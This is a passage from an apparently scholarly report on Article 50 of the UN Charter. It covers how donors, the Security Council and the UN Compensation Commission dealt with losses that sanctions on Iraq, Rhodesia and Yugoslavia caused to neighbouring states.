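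Most of the next steps concerned procedure. In the 1995 resolution *Implementation of Charter provisions related to assistance to 3rd States*, the Assembly recommended that the Council make it easier for affected states to address the sanctions committees. The Secretary-General proposed guidelines in August 1996. *Assistance to third states affected by UN sanctions considered* reports that under these guidelines, committees would handle applications quickly and the Council would invite affected states to its meetings.

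In June 1998 a group of experts met in New York to work out how to measure the losses and what help to offer. They revived several earlier proposals. They recommended that the Council ask the Secretary-General for an advance assessment when it considers sanctions, and that the Secretariat monitor the effects afterwards (United Nations, 2000). For severe cases, they proposed sending a special representative to assess the losses with the government concerned. They also wanted states to share the costs more fairly, and suggested funding procedures similar to those for peacekeeping.

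The Special Committee discussed these ideas in April 1999. According to the United Nations (1999) report on the session, some delegations wanted a permanent and properly financed mechanism, while others thought it premature and preferred to go step by step. The committee agreed only to recommend that the Assembly keep considering the matter.

When the Assembly's legal committee took it up that October, Jordan's representative said it was manifestly unfair for a state to bear the costs of sanctions because it was a neighbour or trading partner of the target. Cuba and Zambia supported a fund and a permanent mechanism, and China thought the idea deserved further consideration. Hungary, which had applied in the 1990s, asked only for gradual steps that would not hinder the Council. Canada proposed suspending the Special Committee for a year because the committee kept returning to proposals without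 broad support. According to a United Nations (1999) press release, Croatia's representative said delegations had begun arriving late as an indirect way of showing what they thought of a topic.

The Council would have had to adopt most of these reforms, but it showed less interest in them than the Assembly did. In 2006, its working group on sanctions reported on how to design and monitor sanctions better. According to the United Nations (2017) report on assistance to affected states, the group made no recommendation explicitly about helping third states, the UN's term for countries other than the target. The Council then ended the group's mandate.

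### Why the requests stopped

Meanwhile, the Council had moved from comprehensive to targeted sanctions. Comprehensive sanctions, such as those on Iraq, stop most trade with a country. Targeted sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, ban them from travelling, or block particular goods such as weapons. Under targeted sanctions, a neighbour can continue most of its ordinary trade with the country.

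These measures can still harm outsiders, for example when a company cannot collect a debt from someone whose account is frozen. The Council has dealt with such cases through exceptions to its asset freezes, which usually allow payments for basic expenses and for contracts signed before the listing, once a government has notified the relevant committee. In 2016 the committees reported 17 notifications or requests of this kind.

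A 2008 United Nations report repeated an earlier finding that targeted sanctions had considerably reduced the need for assistance to third states. In July 2017 the Secretary-General reported that all UN sanctions then in force were targeted, and that the UN's economic department had received no appeal from a third state since 2003. The United Nations' *Draft report* (2024) on the Special Committee's February session also records no formal request since 2003. Neither document names the last state to apply. The comprehensive sanctions on Iraq also ended in 2003.

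States probably stopped making Article 50 requests because the Council's move away from comprehensive sanctions meant they no longer needed to. The requests ended when those sanctions did. Another explanation is that states had learned not to expect anything from Article 50, which the joint memorandum of 1991 and the failure of Turkey's request in 1996 support. But states kept applying after those disappointments began. Bulgaria and Romania both signed the memorandum and applied again over Yugoslavia in 1992, and Turkey applied four years later. If frustration had been the main cause, the requests should have stopped in the 1990s, while comprehensive sanctions were still in force.

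Even so, neighbours may still be losing a lot. According to the 2017 report, nobody had assessed the likely or actual side effects of current sanctions on third states, and the Council had not asked the economic department to do so. Three weeks after the report's date, the Council banned North Korea from exporting coal, iron ore and seafood, a much broader measure than freezing the accounts of listed people. China, the main buyer, voted for the ban and made no formal request for help. As a permanent member, it could defend its interests while the Council was drafting the resolution. A smaller state with a moderate loss may decide that a claim is not worth preparing if the likely result is another general appeal, so the weak procedure probably still discourages some requests.

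Article 50 also applies only to Security Council measures. Many of the heaviest recent losses come from sanctions that the United States, the European Union and their partners imposed without the Council. A state that loses trade to them has to negotiate with the governments that imposed them.

### Where Article 50 stands now

Since 2014, sanctions committees have met more often with states in the target's region, which can use the meetings to raise problems with enforcement. Six committees had held 20 such meetings by mid-2017. The meetings partly meet the Assembly's 1993 request for closer consultation, but they provide no money. Calls for impact studies have also continued, and a 2015 review of UN sanctions recommended assessments before the Council imposes broad sanctions on a trade or financial sector.

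In February 2024 the Special Committee noted that no requests had come in for two decades, but heard that it should keep the subject on its agenda "for preventive purposes". In February 2025, after failing three years running to agree on a substantive report, the committee adopted one. That report, United Nations (2025), has no separate section on third states, but it repeats a call for the Secretariat to get better at assessing the unintended effects of sanctions, because the Secretariat had not developed this ability sufficiently. Delegations made the same request in the Assembly's legal committee that autumn, according to the summary in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

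The Secretary-General issued another report on assistance to third states in 2025, and the Special Committee had the subject on its agenda again in February 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The UN still has no compulsory fund for these losses. If the Council imposed comprehensive sanctions again, a neighbouring state could ask to consult it, and the Secretariat would assess the damage at the Council's request. The General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council have undertaken to mobilise aid in such a case, but each government would decide whether to give any.

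## Cash for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey in 1990–91

In September 1990 the United States organised a donor group outside the UN, the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which raised money mainly for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. Its members had paid about $10.6 billion by October 1991. American officials feared that the embargo on Iraq would fail unless the countries it hurt received substantial aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aid OKd for Nations Hurt by Embargo* (1990).

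### Organising the donors

The US Treasury Secretary, Nicholas Brady, took an estimate of needs to Tokyo on 7 September. The World Bank's *Moeen Qureshi Files* (1990), the papers of one of the bank's senior officials, give the figures as $4.1 billion for Turkey, $3.0 billion for Egypt and $2.0–2.1 billion for Jordan. Brady wanted donors to pay almost a third of the total by the end of September, for refugees, food and oil, and the rest during 1991.

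The donors' estimate for Jordan was close to Jordan's own claim. Its government had reported in August a loss of $1.5 billion a year, which comes to about $2.1 billion over the 17 months to the end of 1991. The estimate for Turkey was much larger than its lost trade could explain. Turkey's trade and pipeline losses, as calculated earlier, were at most roughly $1.2 billion a year, or $1.7 billion over the same period. The donors were mainly estimating each country's shortage of foreign currency, whatever the cause, so their figures also reflected higher oil prices.

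Estimates of the three countries' needs varied widely. France's was $6.3 billion and the European Community's was $9 billion. By late September American officials were talking of $12–14 billion, partly because oil prices had risen. A year later the World Bank found that the crisis had hurt developing countries less than the Bank had first projected (MEES, *Effects of Gulf Crisis not as Severe as First Expected*, 1991).

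Donors also disagreed about who should control the money. The United States proposed a single trust fund. Japan opposed this and suggested a support group for each country, and the European donors sided with Japan. Most of the Group of Seven industrial powers wanted the World Bank to be chair, but the United States insisted on chairing a joint meeting itself, arguing that this would raise the most military and economic help.

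The US Treasury staffed and chaired the group, but each donor decided how much to give, to whom and on what terms. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, any country that gave aid could join. The group met in Washington and Rome, and the IMF and the World Bank attended as advisers.

In February 1991 Lord Kennet asked whether Britain would try to bring the group under the UN, since the US Treasury's first responsibility was to the United States. The Earl of Caithness replied for the government that this would serve "no useful purpose", because the international lenders, which belong to the UN family, already took part (Hansard 1991). This did not answer Kennet's objection, because the lenders only gave advice, and Caithness had said a month earlier that the group had no connection with the UN. A UN body would probably have given the 21 states that applied under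 Article 50 a stronger claim to the money and left donors less free to favour their allies.

### Pledges and payments

On 5 November 1990 the group announced $10.4 billion for the three countries. Hansard (1990) gives the sources as $6.0 billion from Gulf states, $2.2 billion from the European Community and $2.2 billion from other donors. The overall total kept growing, but the amount for the three countries hardly changed over the next ten weeks.

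| Date | Total pledged ($ billion) | For Egypt, Jordan and Turkey | For other countries | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 1990 | – | 10.4 | – | – |
| 17 January 1991 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 2.9 | – |
| 14 February 1991 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 3.1 | – |
| March 1991 | – | – | – | 8.3 |
| July 1991 | 16.1 | – | – | – |
| October 1991 | 16.2 | – | – | 10.6 |

The March figure comes from David Mulford, the US Treasury undersecretary, in MEES's *Gulf Crisis Committee Has Paid Out $8.3mn* (1991), whose headline misprints billions as millions. Mulford expected "substantial additional disbursements" in the coming months, but donors paid only $2.3 billion more by October, leaving about a third of the pledges unpaid with two months of the year to go. In contrast, by mid-November allies had paid 94 percent of the $54 billion they had promised for American military costs, according to GAO's *Persian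 Gulf* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

Saudi Arabia was slow to pay its share. According to MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East, it had agreed to give $3–4 billion to countries hurt by the embargo. In 1990 it earned $14–16 billion more from oil than it had expected, because prices rose and it increased production to replace Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil. An equalising scheme would have made it share that gain. But MERIP calculated that the crisis cost Saudi Arabia at least $10 billion more than this extra income, mostly for arms, foreign troops and aid.

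The totals also add loans, at face value, to grants. Britain and Germany wanted donors to give grants, while Japan and Italy preferred low-interest loans. Japan offered the three countries $600 million at 1 percent interest over 30 years. If they would otherwise have borrowed at 8 percent, and repaid the loan in equal annual instalments, the offer was worth the same to them as a grant of about $340 million.

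### Who received the money

Egypt did best of the three. MERIP reported a World Bank estimate that the crisis would cost Egypt $3.6 billion in foreign exchange, partly offset by $600–700 million a year in extra income from its own oil. Most of the loss was wages that Egyptian workers in the Gulf no longer sent home. Exports to Iraq and Kuwait had been worth only about $500 million a year. Under the UN method, much of the total would count as losses from the invasion and the flight of workers, and much less as losses from the sanctions.

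Egypt received large debt relief in return for its support. The Bush administration won Congress's backing for cancelling $7 billion of Egyptian military debt, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wrote off another $6.6 billion. Saudi Arabia also gave $1.5 billion in loans and grants, and the United Arab Emirates reportedly gave $600 million. In May 1991 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed to cancel in stages about half of what Egypt owed its members.

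Cancelled debt is worth only what the debtor would otherwise have repaid, and Egypt was already behind on its payments. But even if Egypt would have repaid just a quarter of the first $13.6 billion, the relief was worth $3.4 billion. Together with the Saudi and Emirati money, that would cover Egypt's net foreign exchange loss for almost two years.

Turkey had the largest estimated need and was as useful to the coalition as Egypt. It closed Iraq's pipeline and let American aircraft fly combat missions from its bases. Yet the European Community gave Turkey a loan while giving Egypt and Jordan grants, and Japan's offer also consisted of loans. In March 1991 the Bush administration was preparing further packages for Turkey, Egypt, Israel, Jordan and Pakistan. Some of these governments wanted loan guarantees and others wanted arms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Aid Compensating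 Gulf Allies Faces Tough Look-See in Congress*. Turkey later told the UN that its losses far exceeded the help it had received.

Jordan depended on Iraq more than Egypt or Turkey did, but it had fewer willing donors. King Hussein criticised the war, and Jordan went on importing Iraqi oil. The United States suspended military aid to Jordan during the crisis, as GAO's *Jordan* (1992) records. American officials said in September 1990 that Saudi Arabia wanted to help Egypt and Turkey but not Jordan. The Saudis then stopped giving Jordan cheap oil and aid worth about $200 million a year.

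The European Community divided its money differently. The Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War* gives the split, which readers can compare with the American estimate of what each country needed.

| | US estimate of need ($ billion) | Share of need | European Community aid | Share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 3.0 | 33% | $240 million grant | 35% |
| Jordan | 2.0–2.1 | 22% | $205 million grant | 30% |
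| Turkey | 4.1 | 45% | $240 million interest-free loan | 35% |

Jordan's share of the European money was larger than its share of the need, so European donors did not punish it for its politics. But Gulf states made about two thirds of all pledges in January 1991, and Saudi Arabia clearly rewarded its supporters. It gave at least $1 billion to Syria, which had joined the coalition. Yemen stayed neutral, and Saudi Arabia made Yemeni workers find Saudi sponsors or leave. By November 1990 about 700,000 had gone home, which cost Yemen $1–2 billion a year in remittances.

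Losses helped a country qualify for aid, but political alignment strongly influenced how much it received. A donor could defend giving Jordan less, since paying a state that keeps trading with the target rewards weak enforcement. But Saudi Arabia cut off its aid without offering to restore it if Jordan tightened the border, and the cutoff made it harder for Jordan to give up Iraqi oil.

### The European Community's conditions

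The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3557/90*, adopted on 4 December 1990, provided 500 million ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro), mostly as grants. It required the split among the three countries to reflect "an analysis of the injury suffered" and what other donors were giving, which may explain Jordan's relatively large share.

Recipients were to use the money mainly for imports of machinery and spare parts and for government spending that the crisis had made necessary. Each had to submit a spending programme beforehand and a report afterwards. The European Commission, the Community's executive, paid in instalments, and a committee of member states voted on its guidelines. The Commission had to report to the European Parliament and the member governments by the end of February 1992. The Community could not pay anything until it had amended its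 1991 budget, so none of the money could meet the urgent needs that Brady had listed for September.

The regulation's preamble named strict enforcement of the embargo as one reason these countries needed help, but the regulation did not make enforcement a condition of payment. Paying in instalments would have allowed the Commission to suspend aid to a country that let goods through to Iraq, but the Commission's task was to check how recipients spent the money.

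Elsewhere, too, donors thought about aid conditions mainly in terms of economic policy. In March 1991 the coordination group asked the World Bank and the IMF how to organise future aid. The two institutions recommended giving priority to countries that carried out economic reforms (World Bank, *Moeen Qureshi Files*, 1991). Such conditions could make aid more productive, but they gave Jordan and Turkey no extra reason to stop trucks at the Iraqi border.

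### Why Iraq did not pay for the embargo

Neighbours could also hope to recover their losses from Iraq. In April 1991 the Security Council's Resolution 687 made Iraq liable for "any direct loss" that its invasion and occupation of Kuwait had caused to foreign governments, people and companies. The Council created the United Nations Compensation Commission to judge claims and pay them from a share of Iraq's oil income. The commission's Governing Council had the same fifteen members as the Security Council. Graefrath (1995) noted in *Iraqi Reparations and the Security Council* that the word "direct" was open to interpretation.

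The Governing Council interpreted it narrowly. In March 1992 its decision 9 ruled out the embargo, and the economic situation it had caused, as a basis for compensation. Decision 15, the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation* (1993), explained how to apply this:

- When the embargo alone caused a loss, Iraq owed nothing.
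- When the invasion caused part of a loss and the embargo caused the rest, Iraq owed only the part that the invasion had caused.
- When the invasion would have caused the whole loss even without an embargo, Iraq owed all of it.

Suppose Iraqi troops seized $1 million of trucks that a Jordanian haulier had in Kuwait. The haulier also lost $500,000 of trips to Kuwait because of the fighting, and $3 million of contracts to carry goods to Baghdad because of the embargo. It could claim $1.5 million for the trucks and the trips to Kuwait. The trips would qualify even though the embargo also prohibited them, because the invasion would have stopped them anyway. The commission would then deduct any losses that the haulier could reasonably have avoided.

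Decision 15 justified the exclusion on the grounds that the causal link between the invasion and embargo losses was not direct enough. This is debatable, because the Security Council imposed the embargo in response to the invasion. A panel of the commission later accepted that a government's decision does not break the chain of causation if it is a direct and foreseeable result of the invasion, and sanctions against an invader seem fairly foreseeable. There was also a practical case for the exclusion. Decision 15 noted that the embargo had affected oil prices, transport and exporters' markets. Compensating everyone hurt in these ways would have added far more claims on the same oil money that was needed to compensate people who had fled Kuwait or lost property there.

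The rules left little for neighbouring states such as Jordan. Jordanian ministries and agencies asked for $8.14 billion, including interest, in a first batch of claims. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the first instalment of "F2" claims* (1999) awarded $72.2 million, less than 1 percent of that amount. Nearly all of it was for emergency relief to foreigners who had fled through Jordan, about 865,000 people by Jordan's count.

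The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1999) gives the reasons for Jordan's small award. Jordan had bought a $7.7 million tanker because it could no longer rely on trucks from Iraq and Kuwait for its oil. The panel attributed the purchase to the embargo and refused the claim. It also attributed the disruption of shipping at Aqaba to the embargo and its enforcement. Many other claims failed because the costs came too late or Jordan could not document them, so the award does not measure Jordan's losses from the embargo.

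The largest item the panel refused was Jordan's claim for $3.0 billion in lost aid. Jordan said that Arab states had given it about $600 million a year until August 1990. The panel said that Jordan had no legal right to the aid and that the donors themselves had chosen to end it, so Jordan could not recover from Iraq what it had lost by falling out with the Gulf states.

### Thirteen years of losses

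The donors' package covered needs up to the end of 1991, but the embargo on Iraq lasted until May 2003. In the earlier worked example, the neighbour's net loss was $500 million in the first year, $320 million in the second and $140 million in each later year, for a total of $2,360 million over thirteen years. A donor that fully covered only the first 17 months would pay about $633 million, or 27 percent of the total.

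A short-term package was reasonable in September 1990, when nobody knew how long the sanctions would last and losses were at their highest. But once the money arrived, it gave a government no further reason to enforce the sanctions. In the earlier inequality, T fell sharply after 1991 while L remained.

Plans for longer-term help progressed slowly. In 1991 the Gulf states agreed with Egypt and Syria on a new aid fund for those two countries, but not for Jordan or Turkey. In September 1992 the governments were still setting up a commission to oversee the fund's payments, according to MEES's *Damascus Agreement States Form Committee to Consider Implementation* (1992). The Compensation Commission operated for decades and made its last payment in January 2022 (Bettauer, *Introductory Note to Governing Council Decision 277*, 2022), but its rules excluded embargo losses.

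Egypt's debt relief came closest to compensating for a lasting loss, because it lowered the country's repayments for years. It was also the hardest form of aid to withdraw, since a donor can withhold next year's grant if smuggling begins across a border but cannot easily reinstate a debt it has cancelled. Egypt, which had no border with Iraq, got most of this relief. Jordan and Turkey entered 1992 with their Iraqi trade still under embargo and no comparable package to replace the first.

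## Transport routes and customs help for the neighbours of Rhodesia and Yugoslavia

Donors can give aid in kind instead of cash. Some of it replaces what a frontline state has lost, such as a road to a different port when the old route crosses the target's territory. Other aid, such as customs officers and inspection equipment, supports enforcement. In the earlier inequality, a new route lowers L, the net loss, for as long as it works. Customs help mainly raises p, the chance of being caught, because foreign officers can see what crosses the border. The UN organised the first kind of aid for Zambia and Mozambique in the 1970s. In the 1990s, European governments and the United States provided both kinds to Yugoslavia's neighbours.

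### Zambia's route to the sea

Zambia has no coast, and much of its trade went by rail through Southern Rhodesia. In February 1967, two months after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Rhodesia, Zambia told the Secretary-General that it was having trouble with transport, fuel storage and replacement supplies. It did not invoke Article 50. Malawi and Portugal invoked it that month, without success. But when the Council widened the sanctions in May 1968, it asked all UN members to help Zambia, and it repeated the appeal in 1970.

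Despite these appeals, Zambia still relied on the southern route. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Special Mission Established Under Resolution 326 (1973)* (1973) estimates that 900,000 of the 1.43 million tons Zambia imported in 1972, excluding oil delivered by pipeline, came through Rhodesia.

On 9 January 1973 Rhodesia closed its border with Zambia, accusing Zambia of harbouring guerrillas. Reuters reported that Rhodesia lifted the blockade on 1 February, but that Zambia kept the border closed and declared the route permanently broken. On 2 February the Security Council praised Zambia for cutting its remaining ties with Rhodesia and decided to send a mission of four diplomats and six experts. One of the diplomats was Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru, who as Secretary-General in 1990 and 1991 sent out the appeals for the 21 states hurt by the sanctions on Iraq.

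The experts first had to decide how much trade was normal, because years of disruption, a drought and a mine disaster had distorted the statistics. They agreed with Zambia's government to plan for enough imports to maintain people's usual standard of living and let the economy develop as if the crisis had not happened, which came to about 120,000 tons a month. Exports, mainly copper, weighed less and took up less space, so routes that could carry the imports could also carry the exports.

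| Route | Imports in 1972 (tons a month) | Planned imports without the southern route (tons a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia | 75,000 | 0 |
| Tanzania | 25,000 | 65,000 |
| Zaire | 17,000 | 23,000 |
| Malawi | 2,000 | 17,000 |
| Air and other | 1,000 | 15,000 |

The land routes would need more trucks, railway wagons, cranes, storage space, drivers and mechanics to carry these amounts, which the mission expected to cost $124 million. Some of the equipment would go to Malawi's railways, so Malawi would benefit from Zambia's decision even though its own request had failed. Flying in the remaining 15,000 tons would cost about $6.5 million a month until other routes could take them. The longer journeys would also add 31–39 million kwacha a year to Zambia's transport costs, or $50–63 million at the mission's exchange rate.

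The experts thought Zambia would need these arrangements for about three years, until a new railway to the Tanzanian port of Dar es Salaam opened. Over that time, the longer journeys would cost $150–190 million, more than all the equipment.

*Security Council resolution 329 (1973)*, adopted on 10 March, commended Zambia for giving up the southern route "until the rebellion is quelled" and appealed to all states for help. The Secretary-General appointed a senior UN official, Sir Robert Jackson, to coordinate the aid. In November 1973, at the first of the yearly meetings on Zambia, Jackson reported that the response had fully covered capital costs for that year. Donors had a costed list of needs and one official to deal with, which most of the states that applied for help over the 1990 sanctions on Iraq could not offer.

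Later contributions fell short, and between 1973 and 1979 the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a series of resolutions expressing concern at how little aid Zambia was getting and asking for more. In October 1978 Zambia reopened the railway through Rhodesia. War in Angola had closed its line to the Atlantic in 1975, the route through Dar es Salaam was badly congested, and farmers needed imported fertiliser before the planting season. Murphy's *The Development of Economic Sanctions in the Practice of the United Nations* classes Zambia's breaches of the sanctions as self-preservation, unlike the political breaches by South Africa and Portugal.

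The aid programme helped Zambia stay off the southern route for more than five years, but did not make the change permanent. Buying trucks and wagons solved only part of the problem, because Zambia also had to pay higher transport costs every year and depended on railways and ports in other countries.

### Mozambique's request in 1976

Mozambique closed its border with Rhodesia in March 1976, less than a year after gaining independence from Portugal, and invoked Article 50 on 10 March. Within a week, the Council adopted Resolution 386, in which it praised the decision, appealed to all states for immediate help and asked the Secretary-General to organise it. The Secretary-General then opened a special account for contributions.

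Mozambique's losses from sanctions were hard to separate from its losses from war. Rhodesian forces attacked the country, and in June 1977 the Security Council asked states to help it strengthen its defences and recover from the destruction. The United Nations report of 1993 notes that this request fell only partly under Article 50, because the attacks had caused much of the damage. The Economic and Social Council found that aid to Mozambique, too, fell short of its needs. The General Assembly was still citing the 1976 appeal after the sanctions ended, and by then the aid programme was hard to distinguish from ordinary development aid.

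Mozambique nevertheless kept its border with Rhodesia closed until the war there ended. Mozambique and Zambia both supported the guerrillas, but Mozambique had its own ports. It lost the income it had earned from carrying Rhodesia's goods, while Zambia had trouble bringing in its own supplies. This difference probably explains their conduct better than the amount of aid each received.

### What Yugoslavia's neighbours claimed

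The sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia also blocked other countries' trade. The Danube and major roads and railways between south-eastern Europe and the rest of the continent ran through Serbia. At first goods could still cross the country, but in November 1992 the Security Council banned the transit of oil, coal, steel, vehicles and certain other goods without special permission, and called on states to stop ships on the Danube for inspection. In April 1993 it banned almost all transport across Yugoslavia's borders.

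Seven states in the region claimed $18.7 billion in losses. The 1994 United Nations report gives their claims and the part that affected their balance of payments, meaning their earnings from and payments to other countries.

| | Total claim ($ million) | Share of GDP | Balance-of-payments loss ($ million) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 8,973 | 59.7% | 1,282 | June 1992–May 1993 |
| Bulgaria | 3,751 | 28.1% | 1,833 | June 1992–December 1993 |
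| Ukraine | 2,356 | 11.1% | 2,208 | June 1992–May 1993 |
| Macedonia | 1,847 | 115.4% | 464 | One year |
| Hungary | 1,130 | 2.1% | 980 | June 1992–December 1993 |
| Albania | 307 | 46.6% | 63 | One year |
| Slovakia | 288 | 1.9% | 181 | June 1992–December 1993 |

Macedonia's claim can be right only if its economy would have been more than twice as large without the sanctions. Romania's total was seven times its balance-of-payments loss, mostly because it added $3.0 billion for industry and $2.7 billion for farming and food. Adding losses this way can easily include the same loss twice, once as a missing export and again as a factory's lost revenue. None of the seven countries subtracted what they earned by selling the goods to other customers or what they saved on imported inputs they no longer needed. The balance-of-payments figures, which total $7 billion, are more useful, but they are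 probably also too high.

Much of the damage came from detours. Bulgaria said over 60 percent of its exports to European markets, many of them perishable, had passed through the area under sanctions. Hungary's first claim, for $800 million, included $180 million for extra transport costs and $110 million for lost transit income. A Ukrainian shipping company on the Danube expected to lose $350 million by the end of 1993.

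The UN Development Programme tried to make the claims more credible by hiring James Grossman, who chaired the US government's commission on foreign claims. He designed a questionnaire in which firms would list only losses that the sanctions had directly caused, then compared the totals with each country's trade figures. But Macedonia used this method to survey about 170 firms for its claim and still reported losses greater than its GDP. The questionnaire may have made the claims more uniform, but firms still had to judge what they would have sold in normal times.

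### Foreign customs officers at the border

In August 1992, at a conference in London, Yugoslavia's neighbours asked for help enforcing the sanctions. The first Sanctions Assistance Missions, teams of foreign customs officers, started work in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania that October. Others followed in Albania, Croatia, Macedonia and Ukraine. The European Community organised the missions with the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a forum that also included the United States and Russia.

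UIA's *Sanction Assistance Missions (SAMs)* explains that the foreign officers advised the host country's customs service on how to carry out the sanctions. They also helped it spot fraud. The Independent's *Serbian barges flout UN blockade* describes a steady stream of unlabelled Serbian exports with false papers naming Bosnia or Macedonia as their origin. A customs officer in Hungary could not easily tell whether a Macedonian certificate was genuine. The missions therefore had a communications centre in Brussels, SAMCOMM, which connected them with national authorities, followed up suspected violations and reported to the UN sanctions committee.

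Early in the operation, 35 foreign specialists were helping to watch 1,000 kilometres of border. If they worked in three shifts, about a dozen would have been on duty at a time, while more than 700 trucks a day crossed the Serbian-Hungarian border alone. Even so, The Independent reported that the unit had already caught more than 850 sanctions-busters.

In February 1993 the CSCE created the post of sanctions coordinator. The coordinator advised governments in the region and kept in touch with the UN committee. By June the Western European Union, a defence organisation, had eight patrol boats on the Danube, crewed by customs and police officers. NATO and the Western European Union also checked ships in the Adriatic.

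The missions cost little compared with the neighbours' losses. The European Commission funded SAMCOMM, which had 26 staff by March 1995, and other governments paid for 16 of them. If the whole operation had employed 300 people at $150,000 a year each, both high estimates, it would have cost $45 million a year, less than 1 percent of the balance-of-payments losses the neighbours claimed.

### How much still got through

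GAO's *Serbia-Montenegro* (1993) found that neighbouring states still lacked the help they needed to enforce the sanctions. Petroleum was still reaching Serbia, and officials suspected hundreds of other violations. The report was published in April, six months after the first missions began and days after the Security Council tightened the sanctions, so its findings describe the earlier, weaker system.

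A later evaluation was much more positive. *Letter Dated 24 September 1996 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (Somavia, 1996) forwarded a report by officials and experts from 29 countries and several international organisations, who had met in Copenhagen that June. They called the sanctions "remarkably effective" and thought the measures might have been the main reason Serbia's government accepted the 1995 peace agreement. They credited much of this success to international help for the neighbours. But the participants had helped carry out the sanctions, so they were partly judging their own work.

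Dadak disputes their verdict in *The 1992-96 Bulgarian trade data puzzle* by comparing two sets of Bulgarian statistics. According to commercial banks, payments for exports rose by 95 percent in 1994 and payments for imports by 91 percent. Customs offices recorded no such increase. The extra exports would have been worth about $4.5 billion, more than 40 percent of Bulgaria's GDP the year before, yet the economy grew by only 1.8 percent. Dadak concludes that very large quantities of goods for Yugoslavia were passing through Bulgaria.

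The timing supports this explanation. The gap between the two sets of figures was widest in 1994 and 1995, when the sanctions were strictest, and closed after the first quarter of 1996, soon after the Council suspended them. However, banks record payments, not goods, so some of the gap could have come from money leaving the country under false invoices. If even half of the gap was real trade with Yugoslavia, smuggling through Bulgaria was worth over $2 billion in 1994, although Bulgaria had hosted a mission since 1992.

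Smugglers could also avoid the official crossings. AIM Press' *May God Support the Sanctions* describes people from Montenegro crossing Lake Skadar by boat to buy fuel in Albania, without meeting any customs officers.

In *Is It All About Sanctions Busting*, Slavov (2002) looked for smuggling in trade statistics covering 75 countries and nine sets of UN sanctions. The study used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Trade between target countries' neighbours and the rest of the world rose significantly, though it should have fallen if sanctions mainly raised the neighbours' transport costs. The rise could be because neighbours were importing goods for the target and selling the target's exports as their own, or because honest exporters found new customers to replace those they had lost. The study, a preliminary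 draft, does not separate these explanations, so it is weaker evidence of smuggling than the Bulgarian figures.

### The economic aid that followed

The neighbours received substantial loans, mostly through existing programmes. In its 1993 fiscal year the World Bank lent $738 million to Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Ukraine. By June 1994 the IMF had committed $1.67 billion to six of the region's seven applicants and to Uganda, and had paid out $1 billion. The IMF lent these countries more than usual for their size, partly because of the sanctions, but much of the money supported their transition from central planning to a market economy.

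Governments' reports of their aid are also hard to interpret. Many of the projects they listed for the Secretary-General were not meant to offset the sanctions. A later United Nations report lists 477.5 million Deutschmarks of German aid to Albania "since 1987", five years before the sanctions on Yugoslavia began.

Donors planned some aid for the detour routes. At a CSCE meeting in Vienna early in 1994, governments chose eight projects to speed up traffic at busy border crossings and ports. The projects covered truck lanes, parking areas, ferry facilities and customs equipment. The European Union committed 8.6 million ECU, the United States about $3.5 million and Germany one million Deutschmarks, a total of roughly $14 million. The European Commission also planned to spend 100 million ECU on transport in the region that year. But the officials coordinating the sanctions had said beforehand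 that Vienna was not to be a "compensation meeting" under Article 50.

Some proposals would have cost donors much less. Grossman suggested reserving Bosnian reconstruction contracts for firms from the affected states, or giving those states Yugoslavia's unused export quotas. The 1994 United Nations report mentions a proposal to let non-strategic goods cross Yugoslavia through UN-controlled corridors. The corridors would have directly reduced the cost of detours, but required more inspections to stop goods from being unloaded on the way.

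### Whether enforcement help worked better than general aid

For each dollar spent, the customs missions probably did more for enforcement than the loans. The missions found violations and made them harder for host governments to ignore. The loans did not depend on how well a country controlled its border, and most of the neighbours would have needed them for their economic reforms anyway. The border projects made lawful detours faster and gave customs officers better facilities for inspections.

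But inspectors could not remove the reasons for smuggling. Bulgaria's reported balance-of-payments losses were about ten times what the World Bank lent it in the 1993 fiscal year, and fuel and other scarce goods sold at a profit across the border. In the earlier inequality, the missions raised p, but T stayed small and L stayed large. The evidence of heavy smuggling through Bulgaria fits this explanation, although corruption or a weak customs service could have produced the same result even if no one felt the compensation was unfair.

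The evidence cannot isolate the effect of the missions either. The missions expanded around the time the Council tightened the sanctions, froze Yugoslav funds and called for checks on shipping. All of Yugoslavia's neighbours that applied under Article 50 received loans, and nearly all of them hosted missions, so there is no good example of a neighbour that received only one kind of help.

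## Jordan's permitted purchases of Iraqi oil

Donors offered Jordan no lasting aid package after 1991, but the 661 Committee let it keep buying oil from Iraq, its main supplier. Jordan did so openly until the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This cost donors nothing, because Iraq provided the benefit by charging Jordan much less than the market price. From 1991 to 2003, Jordan received nearly $6 billion of Iraqi oil and oil products, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee.

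### The request for a waiver

Jordan's foreign minister invoked Article 50 on 20 August 1990. Jordan claimed a loss of at least $1.5 billion a year, including $310 million that Iraq owed it. Under the UN method, only the part of that debt due within the year would count. Jordan separately reported a $2.6 billion obligation from guaranteeing an Iraqi debt to a third party, which it did not name.

Oil was the most urgent problem, since Iraq supplied more than 85 percent of Jordan's crude. Jordan told the 661 Committee that it bought 16 million barrels a year from Iraq at $16 each, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Illegal Surcharges on Oil-for-Food Contracts and Illegal Oil Shipments* (2005). That is about 44,000 barrels a day, or $256 million a year. Jordan asked for an interim waiver and promised to stop importing Iraqi oil once it had another source.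 But the new supplier would have to match Iraq's below-market price, and Jordan wanted 30-year loans at 3 percent interest to pay for the oil.

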